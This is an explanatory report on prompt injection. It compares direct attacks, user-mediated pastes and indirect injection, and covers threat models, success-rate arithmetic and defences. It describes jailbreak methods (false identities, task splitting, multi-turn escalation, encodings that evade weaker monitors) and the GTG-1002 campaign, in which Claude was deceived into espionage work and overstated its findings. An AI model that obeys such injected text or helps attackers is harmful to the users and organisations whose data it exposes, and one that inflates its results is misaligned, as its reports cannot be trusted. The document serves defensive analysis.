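# Direct prompt attacks and user-mediated injection compared: whom the attacker must deceive, what access each gives, and which defences apply

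## How an assistant reads its input, and three ways hostile text gets in

An AI assistant is a program built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces text in reply. Prompt injection is an attack in which the attacker's text ends up in what the model reads, and the model follows it as if someone entitled to give orders had written it. The attacker can type the text into the assistant himself, or get another person to bring it in by pasting a snippet, clicking a link that fills in the prompt or relaying a message. The text may be identical in both cases, but in the second the attacker must deceive a person as well as the model. If this works, the assistant acts on the text with that person's data and permissions, which the attacker does not have himself.

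### One stream of text

For every reply, the program around the model assembles one long text, called the context, and feeds all of it to the model. The context normally opens with the system prompt, in which the application's developer describes the assistant's purpose and how it should behave. Then come the conversation so far, the user's new message, and anything the program has fetched, such as search results or the output of a tool. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a financial assistant. Its system prompt is an instruction to be helpful and concise. A user asks for a company's net income, gets a figure, and then asks about cash flow. The program retrieves two documents from a database and adds them to the context before the model answers.

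Markers in the text separate these parts and give each a role: "system" for the developer, "user" for the person typing, "assistant" for the model's earlier replies, and in many products another for tool output. The model reads these markers in the same stream as the rest of the text. Developers train it to treat each passage according to its role, and it mostly does, but nothing outside the model stops it from obeying an instruction in the wrong part.

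Databases had a similar problem, which has largely been solved. A web shop that looks up a customer by name can use a parameterized query, which sends the database the command and the name separately, so the database will not run the name as a command whatever the customer typed. Language models have no such separation. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that keeps a list of language-model risks, makes the same comparison and finds no clean equivalent, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide to the list by the software vendor Respan.

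Labels and structure do help. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) collected instructions that people had planted in real web pages and ran 5,200 trials asking 13 models to summarise such pages. When the program had stripped a page down to plain text, the models followed the planted instruction in up to 8% of trials, with the highest rates among smaller models. When the page's structure survived, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. However, most of the planted prompts were crude. Nearly all simply told the model to drop its task, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. The low rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an attacker would succeed with text tuned to one particular model.

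Some developers go further and rank the roles in an instruction hierarchy. They train the model to place the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in a third party's document. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one, and it should treat a command inside a retrieved web page as information about the page. Vassilev and colleagues list such training among the mitigations for injected text, but warn that current mitigations do not give full protection.

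The hierarchy ranks text by the channel it arrives through. Any text in the user's input field gets the user's rank, no matter who wrote it. An ordinary text box passes on the characters but not their provenance (a record of where they came from).

### Sessions, tools and memory

A chatbot that only produces text can at worst say something bad. Most of the danger to other people comes from the session, tools and memory around the model. A session is one logged-in use of an assistant, with the account's history, files and tools. Tools are functions that the program runs when the model's output calls for them, such as searching a mailbox or sending a message. Memory is the set of facts and preferences that the assistant stores and uses in later conversations.

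Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistant to Double Agent*, studied OpenClaw, a personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer, and they write down how these pieces fit together. At each step $t$ the assistant chooses an action $a_t$ with probability

$$\pi(a_t \mid o_t) = L(a_t \mid p_{sys}, o_t, T)$$

where $L$ is the language model, $p_{sys}$ the system prompt, $T$ the set of tools and $o_t$ the observation, meaning everything else the model has in front of it at that moment. An action is either a piece of text or a tool call. The user's message, outside content, the results of earlier tool calls and items from memory all go into $o_t$ together.

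The formula treats all of that as one input and doesn't record who wrote which part. A hostile sentence anywhere in $o_t$ can therefore raise the probability of a tool call that the user never wanted. The result of that call goes into the next observation, and the loop continues. The program also retrieves memories $m_t = R(o_t, D)$ from a store $D$ and adds them to the observation, so a hostile sentence saved in $D$ can return weeks later in an unrelated conversation. Wang and colleagues count an attack on OpenClaw as successful if it leaks private data, triggers a forbidden tool call, or causes harm after the attacker has stopped supplying input.

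### Three routes, and why a jailbreak is not one of them

In a direct prompt attack, the attacker sends the payload (his instructions to the model) himself, through his own account or a public interface. In user-mediated injection, he gets another person to enter the payload into that person's own assistant. The person may paste it, pass it on from a message, or click a prefilled link, a web address that opens the assistant with a prompt already in the input field. In indirect prompt injection, he leaves the payload in a web page, email or file that the assistant reads while doing a task, and nobody enters it as a prompt.

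| Route | Who enters the payload | Role it normally arrives under | Whose session it runs in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt attack | The attacker | User | The attacker's |
| User-mediated injection | A deceived person | User | The deceived person's |
| Indirect prompt injection | Nobody; the assistant fetches it | Tool output or retrieved content | That of whoever set the task |

User-mediated injection is awkward to classify mostly because the hostile text arrives in the user role, as in a direct attack, but in the session of someone other than the attacker, as in an indirect one. Some borderline cases depend on how the user presents the text. Hostile text in a stranger's document counts as indirect injection if she attaches the document and asks for a summary, because she has supplied it as material to read. It counts as user-mediated if she copies a paragraph from the document and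 submits it as her request.

The two routes also suit different hiding places. About 70% of the planted prompts that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of a page that a browser does not display, such as headers, comments and metadata. An assistant that fetches the page may read these prompts, but a person who selects text with a mouse will generally not copy them, so most prompts planted for machines are unlikely to work through copy and paste.

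A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The term describes the attacker's goal and doesn't specify how the text reaches the model. Official sources are somewhat inconsistent on this point. Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as a kind of direct prompting attack, but a few pages later they list it among the techniques for indirect injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, whereas Simon Willison, the programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, has insisted they are separate.

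Certain goals go naturally with certain routes. Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals into four: making the system unavailable, corrupting its output, extracting private information, and enabling misuse, by which they mean getting round the owner's restrictions on the system. Someone who wants forbidden instructions for his own use can ask for them from his own account, but making the assistant misbehave there won't get him another person's mail. The pairing is loose, though, because a payload that a victim pastes may have to overcome a refusal before the assistant will send anything. A good score on jailbreaks typed by a tester is evidence about one goal on one route, not about the whole assistant.

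### From one's own chatbot to other people's

Early attacks were nearly all direct. In 2022, Perez and a co-author showed that a prompt could make applications built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model, abandon their task or reveal the developer's instructions. Soon after ChatGPT's release, users found that they could get around its refusals by describing a fictional scenario without restrictions or by having it pretend to be in a "developer mode". These people were attacking their own sessions or a public chatbot, and the company running the service had the most to lose.

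In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) asked "what if it is not the user prompting?" Assistants had by then begun to search the web and read email, so a stranger could plant text where someone else's assistant would find it. They describe four ways of delivering an injection. Passive methods place the payload where retrieval will find it, such as a web page that search engines rank highly, a social media post or a code repository. Active methods send it to the target, for instance in an email that the assistant will process. In user-driven injections, the attacker tricks people into entering the prompt themselves. Hidden injections use a short first instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one, or conceal the payload in an image or an encoding.

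Greshake and colleagues give one short paragraph to user-mediated injection, under the earlier name "user-driven injection". They cite an exploit in which a website inserted a prompt into text that a visitor had copied, and the visitor unknowingly pasted it into ChatGPT with the rest. They add that an attacker could dare people to try a prompt written in a language they cannot read. They say these techniques may be "even simpler" than the others, which seems right, since the attacker does not have to predict what the assistant will retrieve.

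The four categories overlap, because "hidden" describes concealment and can apply to any of the other three. Greshake and colleagues also class all four as indirect injection, which groups text pasted by a user with text fetched by a machine. That made sense for a paper whose point was that the attacker and the user can be different people. It is less helpful for choosing defences, because pasted text has the user's authority, while fetched text does not in a system with a working instruction hierarchy.

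### Where the official lists put a deceived user

Later classifications mostly kept two categories, direct and indirect, and they do not agree about what separates them.

The March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev and colleagues) distinguishes direct from indirect attacks by who the attacker is and what he controls. In a direct attack, the attacker is the primary user and has query access, which means he can send prompts to the model. In an indirect attack, the attacker is a third party with resource control, which means he can alter documents or web pages that the model will take in while running. Suppose an employee pastes in a prompt that a stranger sent to her phone. The stranger is a third party and the employee is the victim, as in an indirect attack. But he controls nothing that the assistant reads, and the payload arrives as a query, as in a direct attack. The case is therefore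 indirect if classified by who attacks, but it fits neither category if classified by what the attacker controls.

OWASP's 2025 list classified injections by channel. It defined a direct injection as a user's prompt that changes the model's behaviour in unintended ways, even if the user supplies it inadvertently. The employee's paste is therefore an unintentional direct injection. This category correctly reflects the channel but not whether an attacker is involved, so it also covers a customer who confuses a chatbot by accident. An assessor who follows NIST would probably classify the pasted prompt as indirect, while one who follows OWASP's 2025 wording would classify it as direct.

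The two-way split also appears in guidance for ordinary organisations. *Artificial Intelligence Prompt Injection*, from the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, illustrates direct injection with an attacker typing into a chat box, and indirect injection with a user asking for a summary of a page that contains hidden instructions. A reader who checked an assistant against those two examples would have no reason to consider links or clipboards.

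OWASP (2026) published a new edition on 3 August 2026. According to Respan's summary, the new entry on prompt injection covers input that no user supplied, that no human could read or that the interface does not show. The channels it names are retrieved content, tool output, images, audio, intermediate reasoning and persistent memory. This list is longer than before, but it does not include a person who passes on somebody else's text.

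Prompt injection kept first place in OWASP's 2026 ranking. Respan reports that OWASP based a quarter of the ranking on 6,639 real incidents and the rest on a vote of practitioners, and that prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone. The project's leaders attribute the low count to good defences, which leave fewer successful attacks to record. Incidents may also be under-recorded, at least for user-mediated injection, because someone who pasted a prompt may never learn that it was malicious.

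OWASP maps its 2026 entries to NIST's framework and to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, so an assessor may meet the same finding under several codes. A code can also change meaning between editions. LLM06 meant "Excessive Agency" in OWASP's 2025 edition and means "Unbounded Consumption" in the current one. NIST's status page for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) lists an error on page x, where the index of attack identifiers begins. A finding is less likely to be misread if a plain sentence beside the code states who wrote the text, who entered it and in whose session it ran.

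### One assistant, reached three ways

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that can read their mail and files, send messages in their name and remember their preferences. Ana works in accounts, and an attacker wants copies of the supplier contracts in her folders. The assistant's powers are ordinary. Wang and colleagues collected 131 OpenClaw skills (add-on tools) that an attacker could misuse. The largest group, with 22 skills, was for sending email and other messages, and another 16 skills read and wrote files or automated the system.

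The attacker might prompt the assistant directly, perhaps from his own account while working a temporary job at the company. He types his payload into the assistant, which receives it under the user role. Anything he gets the assistant to do happens in his own session, with his mailbox and files. He can't reach Ana's contracts unless the company has been careless with file permissions.

The attacker can also go through Ana. He posts a long prompt on a forum for bookkeepers and says it will tidy up supplier records. Ana reads the first few lines, copies the whole prompt and pastes it into the assistant. The assistant also receives this text under the user role, but in a session that can open the contracts.

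He could also email Ana an invoice with the payload in the attachment, which would require little involvement from her. On Monday morning she makes a routine request for a summary of her new mail. The assistant opens the attachment with a tool, and the payload enters the context as tool output.

Memory makes the last two worse. If the payload gets the assistant to store a false preference, such as copying all correspondence with suppliers to an outside address, that preference remains after Ana closes the conversation and deletes the email. A payload can also switch routes. The invoice might include a note asking her to paste a "reference text" into her assistant to speed up payment, and if she does, an attack that began in her inbox reaches the assistant with the same authority as her own messages.

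## Working out whom the attacker has to deceive

Suppose an attacker has stolen the supplier contracts from Ana's folders. The company needs to know whom the attacker fooled, and about what, before it can decide whether to spend money on the model, staff training or file permissions. Calling the incident "prompt injection" would be accurate but wouldn't help much with that decision, because the term covers both attacks that fooled Ana and attacks that hardly involved her.

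### Five questions

An assessor can put the same five questions to a reported attack or an imagined one:

1. Who wrote the hostile text?
2. Who entered it into the assistant, if anyone did?
3. Whose account did it run in?
4. Who believed something false?
5. What did each of them have to believe?

Which of the three routes the attack took depends on who wrote the text and who, if anyone, entered it. The account determines which data and permissions the payload could use. Each false belief marks a point where a defence could have stopped the attack, because the attacker needed all of them.

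Saying that a model "believed" something is shorthand for saying that it acted as it would have if that thing were true, for instance as if Ana herself wanted the contracts sent out.

The attacker's goal determines what the model has to accept. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) proposes a scheme for labelling injections and separates two goals that other writers group together as "privilege escalation". In alignment bypass, the attacker has to overcome the model's refusal training or the restrictions in its system prompt. In capability abuse, the attacker steers the assistant into using permissions it already has, so there is no refusal to overcome. Ana's assistant, for example, sends files every day. It becomes a confused deputy (a program that uses its own or its user's permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them) once it accepts that Ana wants this file sent to this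 address.

People have to accept the text too. McHugh calls the harmless-looking text around a payload the "carrier", and it is partly meant to survive human review. He compares this with the NIST Phish Scale, which rates how hard a phishing email is to detect. The rating depends on the visible warning signs and on how well the pretext suits its audience. For example, a prompt for tidying up supplier records would suit the readers of a bookkeepers' forum very well.

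Writing down all five answers helps even when the route seems obvious, because research papers, like the official lists, often have no category for a deceived user. McHugh allows only two values for delivery, one where the attacker is the user and one where he plants text in content that the system consumes on its own, so Ana's paste fits neither. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI agents that operate websites, similarly separates malicious users from hostile web pages. But *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) still uses the category of user-driven injection from Greshake and colleagues.

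### The workplace assistant by each route

| | Direct | User-mediated | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the text | The attacker | The attacker | The attacker |
| Who entered it | The attacker | Ana | Nobody; the assistant opened the invoice |
| Whose account ran it | The attacker's staff account | Ana's | Ana's |
| What a person had to believe | Nothing | That the prompt tidies up supplier records and does nothing else | At most, that the invoice was ordinary mail |
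| What the model had to accept | That this user may have what he asks for | That Ana wants everything in the prompt done | That text inside an invoice is an instruction to follow |

The model makes its smallest mistake in the user-mediated case, because Ana really did submit the prompt. Even a model that followed its instruction hierarchy perfectly would give the text her authority, so deceiving Ana makes the model much easier to deceive. The only clue is in the content, where a request to tidy up records includes an instruction to send contracts to a stranger.

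The direct attacker has to persuade only the model, not another person, but this may gain him little because the file permissions on his own account still apply.

The invoice requires a larger mistake from the model and almost none from Ana. Attackers can make the model's mistake more likely by writing text that seems to belong to the task. Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues call this a task-aligned injection in *Mind the Web* (2025). Their planted notes appear to help with the agent's task, for example by suggesting one more page to visit for a fuller analysis, rather than ordering the agent to abandon it.

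An emailed payload may also have to get past a spam filter, which is increasingly another AI model. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* describes phishing emails padded with harmless text in a font too small for people to see, in one case an entire romance novel. The senders apparently hoped that an AI filter would rate the whole message as innocent. Sublime Security, which spotted the emails, did not see the trick work.

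### Borderline cases

A student copies a jailbreak from a forum and pastes it into her own chatbot to get an answer that the model would otherwise refuse. This is a direct attack rather than user-mediated injection, even though a stranger wrote the text. She is the attacker because she knows what the text is for and wants the result, and the text deceives only the model. NIST's glossary entry for *prompt injection* would cover this attack, since the entry requires only that untrusted input be combined with a prompt built by a higher-trust party, such as the application's designer.

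The answer changes if the stranger has hidden an instruction in the jailbreak to send him the student's chat history. When she pastes the text, she is making a direct attack on the provider's rules, but she is also the victim of his user-mediated injection. A workable test is whether she would still have entered the text if she had read and understood all of it.

When a user asks an assistant to summarise a hostile page, the injection is indirect, because she enters only her own request and the payload arrives when the assistant reads the page. This holds even though nothing would have happened without her request, and even if the attacker tricked her into opening the page. In that case the write-up should record that he deceived a person as well, though a warning about pasted text would not have helped her. The attack is harder to classify if she copies the whole page into the text box under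 the words "summarise this". She means the page as material to read, but the application gives it the same authority as her own words. Either label is defensible if the assessor records both what she intended and how the application treated the text.

One email can also target both the reader and the assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a phishing campaign that did this, based on an analysis the security company Barracuda published on 7 October 2026. The sample looked like internal mail. Its sender and recipient were the same mailbox, and it came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get through reputation filters. The reader saw a password-protected attachment and the password to open it. The attachment led to credential theft or malware. A hidden instruction could make an assistant present the email as legitimate or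 urgent when summarising the inbox. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

The email format makes it easy to write for two audiences. Daniel Rapp of the security company Proofpoint told IEEE Spectrum that an email contains headers, plain text and HTML, and the reader does not see all of it.

By the five questions, the Barracuda email is an indirect injection combined with ordinary phishing. Nobody enters the hidden instruction, and the attachment would work just as well on someone with no assistant. The attacker deceives the model in order to reach the person, which is the reverse of what happened with Ana's paste. Another of Barracuda's examples follows the same order. Hidden text in an invoice email makes the assistant list a change to a vendor's payment details as a priority, and an employee then wires the money herself, so the attack works even if the assistant has no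 permission to make payments.

This can work on people with security training. Trained staff distrust emails but tend to trust what the assistant tells them about those emails, according to Mynavi News' *Copilotに フィッシング攻撃のリスクが判明、AIがだまされる時代に* (2026), a Japanese report on Permiso Security's study of Microsoft's Copilot. The attack was unreliable, and Copilot sometimes ignored the planted text or refused to follow it. Greshake and colleagues had earlier got Bing Chat to persuade a user over a whole conversation. Their planted prompt told it to be persuasive without raising suspicion but named no technique. Bing Chat asked a tester posing as a journalist about his work and, once he gave a name, offered him a link with a personal code.

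Some text fools both the user and the assistant without containing any instruction. *Attacks by Content* (2025) uses that name for persuasive messages left where an agent will find them, such as the misinformation and scams that already mislead people. If a web page falsely states that a supplier has changed banks, Ana and her assistant may both act on it. A defence that separates data from instructions would not help, because the model has not mistaken data for an instruction. The paper proposes automated fact-checking instead.

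An employee may also pass on an outsider's request. Suppose a caller claims to be a supplier and asks her to send a list of open orders to a new address. If she types the request in her own words, the assistant receives a genuine instruction from someone entitled to give it, and the caller has deceived only her. This is ordinary fraud, and training the model against injection would not prevent it. If the caller sends a ready-made prompt and she pastes it, this is user-mediated injection, because the prompt can contain things she has not noticed or understood. If a colleague had forwarded her the prompt in good faith, the caller would still be its author and would have deceived the colleague too.

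The caller might also write his request into a ticket that the assistant reads on its own, which makes the attack indirect. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) studies an attacker in roughly this position. He is a legitimate vendor, buyer or code contributor who can write only where his role normally allows, and he tries to distort a decision that is already part of the assistant's task.

The account needs a separate question because an attacker may be using a stolen login. Chadha, in *Your email knows where your money is*, describes a simulation in which Barracuda's testers used Copilot from a compromised employee account. They wrote and entered the prompts themselves, as in a direct attack, but the prompts ran with access to the employee's mail. Copilot helped them draft a message in the employee's style, and the CEO clicked the link in it. In the CEO's mailbox they found a pending transfer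 of $247,500, and they got the finance team to change the payee. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) calls the chatbot "a massive asset" for getting through a full inbox, but Copilot gave the attackers no new privileges. To use it, they mainly had to pass as the employee, and the login system is responsible for checking that.

### The odds of a direct attack

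A direct attacker can keep trying. *PromptSleuth* (2025), a paper on detecting injections, assumes that he can send unlimited prompts and learn from each refusal, and compares him to a social engineer working on a clerk. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, then $k$ independent tries all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and the chance of at least one success is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ = 1% and $k$ = 300, this is about 95%. With $p$ = 0.1% and the same number of tries, it is about 26%, and the attacker would need roughly 3,000 tries to reach 95%. These inputs, like all the others below, are illustrative and are not measurements of any product.

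### Counting the victims of a user-mediated attack

A user-mediated attacker generally gets one try per person, but he can reach many people. The expected number of victims is

$$E = N \times a \times m \times v$$

where $N$ is the number of people reached, $a$ the share who act (by pasting the prompt or clicking the link), $m$ the share of those runs in which the model obeys, and $v$ the share of the remaining accounts that hold something worth taking. Suppose a post reaches 10,000 people and 2% of them enter the prompt, which makes 200. The model obeys in 30% of those runs, or 60, and half of the 60 accounts have something to take. The attacker can expect 30 victims.

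That is a count of people, so it can't be compared with the 95% above. It also depends heavily on the size of the audience. An attacker who sends the same prompt to the 50 people in one finance department can expect 0.15 victims, which means about a 14% chance of getting at least one. But a pretext written for those 50 would probably persuade more than 2% of them.

For the indirect route, $a$ becomes the share of users whose assistant reads the planted text during a task the text can affect. The vendor in *Beyond Instruction Override* does not know the user's exact task, so he can't ensure that the assistant reaches the decision he wants to distort. The experiment therefore pairs each attack with a task that leads to that decision. The resulting success rate corresponds to $m$ alone, so treating it as the share of users harmed overestimates the danger.

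### Where the arithmetic misleads

The first formula is only right if the tries are independent, and they rarely are. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a weakness to some family of prompts, in which case each prompt works 10% of the time, and that otherwise none of them works. The average success rate per try is still 1%. But 300 tries from that family give about a 10% chance of success instead of 95%, because there is a 90% chance that none of the prompts can work. The formula can also give too low a figure, since an attacker who learns from refusals raises $p$ as he goes.

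When everyone pastes the same payload into the same model, the outcomes are correlated, so the payload may work for nearly all of them or nearly none. If 100 people paste a payload that has a 30% chance of working for everybody and otherwise works for nobody, the average is 30 victims, but the actual number is either 100 or zero. A company planning for 30 would be badly prepared for 100.

The shares in the second formula also affect one another. A payload full of strange characters might work better on the model but worse on Ana, who has to find it plausible enough to paste. An assessor who takes $m$ from a test of machine-tuned prompts and $a$ from a study of well-written phishing emails may be combining figures that no single payload could achieve.

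### Rehearsal on the attacker's own account

An attacker can use both formulas, which is the biggest problem with treating them as alternatives. He opens his own account with the same assistant, fills it with dummy contracts and tries versions of the payload until one works. He then posts that version for other people to paste. The attack on Ana thus begins with a direct phase, in which he can make as many attempts as the provider allows.

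Suppose an untested payload makes the model obey in 1% of runs. Posted to the same 10,000 people, it would produce one victim on average. If the attacker first finds a version that works in 30% of runs, the same post would produce 30. He didn't use a victim's account for the 300 tries it took to find that version, so Ana's employer has no record of them, though the provider may find one if it looks.

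Greshake and colleagues tested their own attacks on Bing Chat in much this way. They put prompts in the comments of local web pages and opened the pages in a browser whose sidebar let Bing Chat read them, so they did not have to publish anything. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) assumes the attacker can prepare even better because he has "whitebox" access, meaning he can inspect the model's internals while he tunes his text. That is realistic when the target runs on a model that anyone can download, but much less so when it runs on a closed commercial one.

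Rehearsal does not perfectly predict how the real attack will go. The victim's assistant may have other tools, a different system prompt and years of stored memories, and Wang and colleagues assume in their threat model that the attacker does not know what is in the user's memory or private files. Results also depend on the channel. Bing Chat ended the session when Greshake and colleagues typed in jailbreak prompts, but complied with such prompts when it read them from a page, so a direct rehearsal would have understated how well the indirect attack worked. Rehearsal should be a better guide when the victim pastes the text, because the payload arrives in the user role both times.

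The attacker can also test which messages deceive people. Help Net Security's *How attackers poison AI tools and defenses* (2025) reports that attackers use AI to test different subject lines and body texts, much as marketers do, to learn which ones get past defences and tempt more people to click. These trials need real recipients, any of whom may report the message.

### Which number each defence lowers

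| Defence | Direct attack | User-mediated injection |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | Lowers $p$ | Lowers $m$, if the payload asks for something the model would refuse |
| Limiting tries and suspending abusive accounts | Lowers $k$ | Lowers $m$ indirectly, by hampering rehearsal |
| Removing hostile posts and blocking known links | Little effect | Lowers $N$ |
| Training staff and showing the whole prompt before it runs | No effect | Lowers $a$ |
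| Asking the user to confirm a sensitive action | Little effect; the attacker confirms it himself | Lowers the share of obeyed runs that end in harm |
| Narrowing access to files and tools | Lowers what a success is worth | Lowers $v$ |

The same improvement can reduce risk by very different amounts on the two routes. If better training halves $p$ from 1% to 0.5%, a direct attacker with 300 independent tries still has about a 78% chance of success. Halving any one factor in the second formula halves the expected number of victims, from 30 to 15.

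The least dependable of those factors is $m$, because the attacker can test payloads on his own account until he finds one that the improved model obeys. He can raise $a$ only by experimenting on people who might report him. Practice also doesn't give him access to contracts in a folder that Ana's assistant cannot open.

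## Direct attacks: what the attacker does and what he needs

A direct attacker rarely gets what he wants with his first prompt. He reads the answer, changes the prompt and tries again until the model complies or he gives up. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprinted New York Times report, describes four experts doing this at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They asked a chatbot in various ways how to make anthrax, and it refused. They then used a program to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of materials and a recipe.

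A person running the loop by hand can read a refusal, guess what triggered it and try something different. A program's changes are usually less clever, but it can make far more of them. In a typical set-up, one model writes prompts, the target answers them and another model scores the answers, so the program can keep and vary the most promising prompts. OpenAI has trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, to test its own products. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which reports on the risks of GPT-5.6, says that GPT-Red learned by self-play, improving by repeatedly attacking a defending model.

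### Why it matters that he sees the answers

Suppose an attacker has to get five parts of a prompt right, such as the setting it describes and the wording of the request, and has four options for each. If he learns only whether the whole prompt worked, he may have to try all 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. If he could see from each answer which parts were right, he could settle them one at a time in fewer than 20 tries.

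The attacker learns little from a flat refusal, but a vague, relevant answer suggests that he is close to succeeding. It also helps him to know what stopped him, because many products add classifiers, separate programs that check the conversation and can block a reply. If a reply breaks off halfway, the model was probably complying when a classifier blocked the rest.

OpenAI gave its outside testers much more information than that. For GPT-5.6, they could see how the classifiers labelled each message and read the reasoning of the model that decides what to block. OpenAI says this let them look for weak points far more systematically than ordinary access would have. Real attackers do not get this information, so the time a tester takes to succeed is not a direct estimate of how long an attacker would take.

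The attacker also has to judge whether the model's answer works. A model that complies may still be wrong, and an attacker with no training in biology can't easily tell a working recipe from one that is merely plausible, so he may stop at a useless answer. Results are easier to check in hacking, because he can run the code and see what happens.

An attacker who gets other people to paste his payload usually won't see their assistants' answers, which is a large part of why he first tests it on an account of his own.

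### What each level of access adds

The attacker needs only a free chat account to run the loop by hand. His text arrives in the user role, below the developer's system prompt, and all the product's filters apply. The provider can also limit his messages or suspend his account.

A paid interface for programs (an API) lets him automate the loop. It generally also lets him write the system prompt, and many services let him submit a whole conversation at once, including replies the model never gave. The provider still runs the model, however, and can watch what he does with it. Some providers also offer fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the customer supplies. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) warns that fine-tuning and interfaces without the usual safeguards may add weaknesses that are hard to fix.

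The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and some developers publish them for anyone to download. An attacker who has them hardly needs to deceive anything. He can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals, as AISI notes, and he can run the model without the classifiers. The developer can't patch his copy afterwards. The attacker can also inspect the model's internals to search for effective prompts, which he may then try on closed models.

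Downloadable models tend to be less capable than closed ones. AISI estimated that they were four to eight months behind the best closed models at the end of 2025. This lag matters little if the attacker wants something that last year's closed models could already do, but for newer capabilities he still has to get past a provider's safeguards.

### The false beliefs behind the main kinds of attack

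The simplest kind of direct attack gives the model a false context or identity. The attacker claims to be someone entitled to an answer, or describes a setting, such as a novel, in which the answer would do no harm. Kumari's *Explained* describes early examples, the "Do Anything Now" prompts, which tried to make ChatGPT ignore its rules. The attacker tries to deceive the model about who is asking or what the answer is for, so that it treats the request as acceptable.

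Claims about identity are hard to handle because many of them are true. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and they ask a model for much the same help as a criminal would. The model can judge the claim only from the text. If it refuses everyone who makes such a claim, it cannot help the honest ones.

An attacker can also split a harmful task into parts that each have an ordinary use. The attacker deceives the model by presenting each part as the whole task. Each answer may be acceptable on its own, so a model that judges each request separately may have no reason to refuse. But the attacker has to know the subject well enough to divide the task and combine the results, and a provider that compares conversations may notice the pattern.

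Other attackers start with innocent questions and move gradually towards what they want over several turns. In 2024 Microsoft described one such method, Crescendo, and found that it could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. Unlike in a split task, the final request may be one the model would have refused at the start, but the model responds as if it were a small step from the earlier discussion. Some attackers skip the conversation and fill the context with invented examples of an assistant complying, so that the model continues the pattern.

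A request can also be disguised with coded language, odd spelling or translation. Researchers in Italy used verse to get past the safety controls of 31 AI systems, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*. The model must understand a disguised request to answer it usefully, but it acts as if the request were not a kind it was trained to refuse. Sometimes the disguise is meant to fool a classifier instead. AISI gives the example of an attacker who talks to a capable model in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model can't follow.

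An attacker who uses automated search may not have a particular lie in mind. The program keeps whatever works, which might be a persuasive story or a string of characters that means nothing to a person. With a meaningless string, it is hard to say what the model was deceived about, other than whether it should answer. Training a model to reject familiar cover stories would probably not help much against such strings.

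These methods combine well, and the best-known real case used at least two of them.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

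The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was taking part in defensive testing. They also built a program that broke each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate in isolation, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate instances of Claude.

Claude was therefore wrong about who was asking, why, and what the jobs would achieve together. A real security firm could have given it nearly the same instructions, but would have had the target's permission, which Claude could not check by reading the prompt. The operators ran Claude in their own sessions and it attacked the targets from outside, so they did not need anyone at the 30 organisations to paste a prompt or click a link.

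Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the major steps, such as moving from scanning to breaking in. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. But Claude often overstated its results. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims.

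Outsiders mostly have to take Anthropic's word for this account. The company did not name the targets, reproduce the prompts or publish technical traces, such as network addresses, that other companies could have compared with their own records.

The 80% to 90% figure seems particularly uncertain. Anthropic bases it on the speed, volume and pattern of the activity, which at its peak reached several operations per second. That is good evidence that a program was sending the requests, but weaker evidence of how much of the thinking Claude did. The operators relied heavily on ordinary open-source hacking tools, which can also work much faster than a person. Anthropic could see only what happened in Claude, so it may have missed human work done elsewhere. It also has a commercial interest in the subject, as it goes on to recommend AI for defence.

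The claim that the operators deceived Claude is better supported, because Anthropic could examine how they had used its own product. The deception worked only for a time, because the sustained activity eventually triggered detection and Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them.

### How much work a jailbreak takes

Testers usually measure how long it takes, or how much it costs, to find a universal jailbreak, which works across many forbidden requests without a redesign for each. Their criteria for success differ. AISI looks for answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, while others count the share of requests that the model answers.

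The focus on universal jailbreaks makes sense for long tasks. OpenAI argues that serious hacking takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that the effort would rise exponentially if an attacker needed a new jailbreak for each one. This is right if one refusal ruins the whole attempt. With a 90% chance of success per turn, he would get through 100 turns in a row about once in 38,000 attempts. If he can retry the turn that failed, he needs only about 111 tries to complete all 100. The difficulty therefore depends largely on whether he loses his progress or his account when a turn fails.

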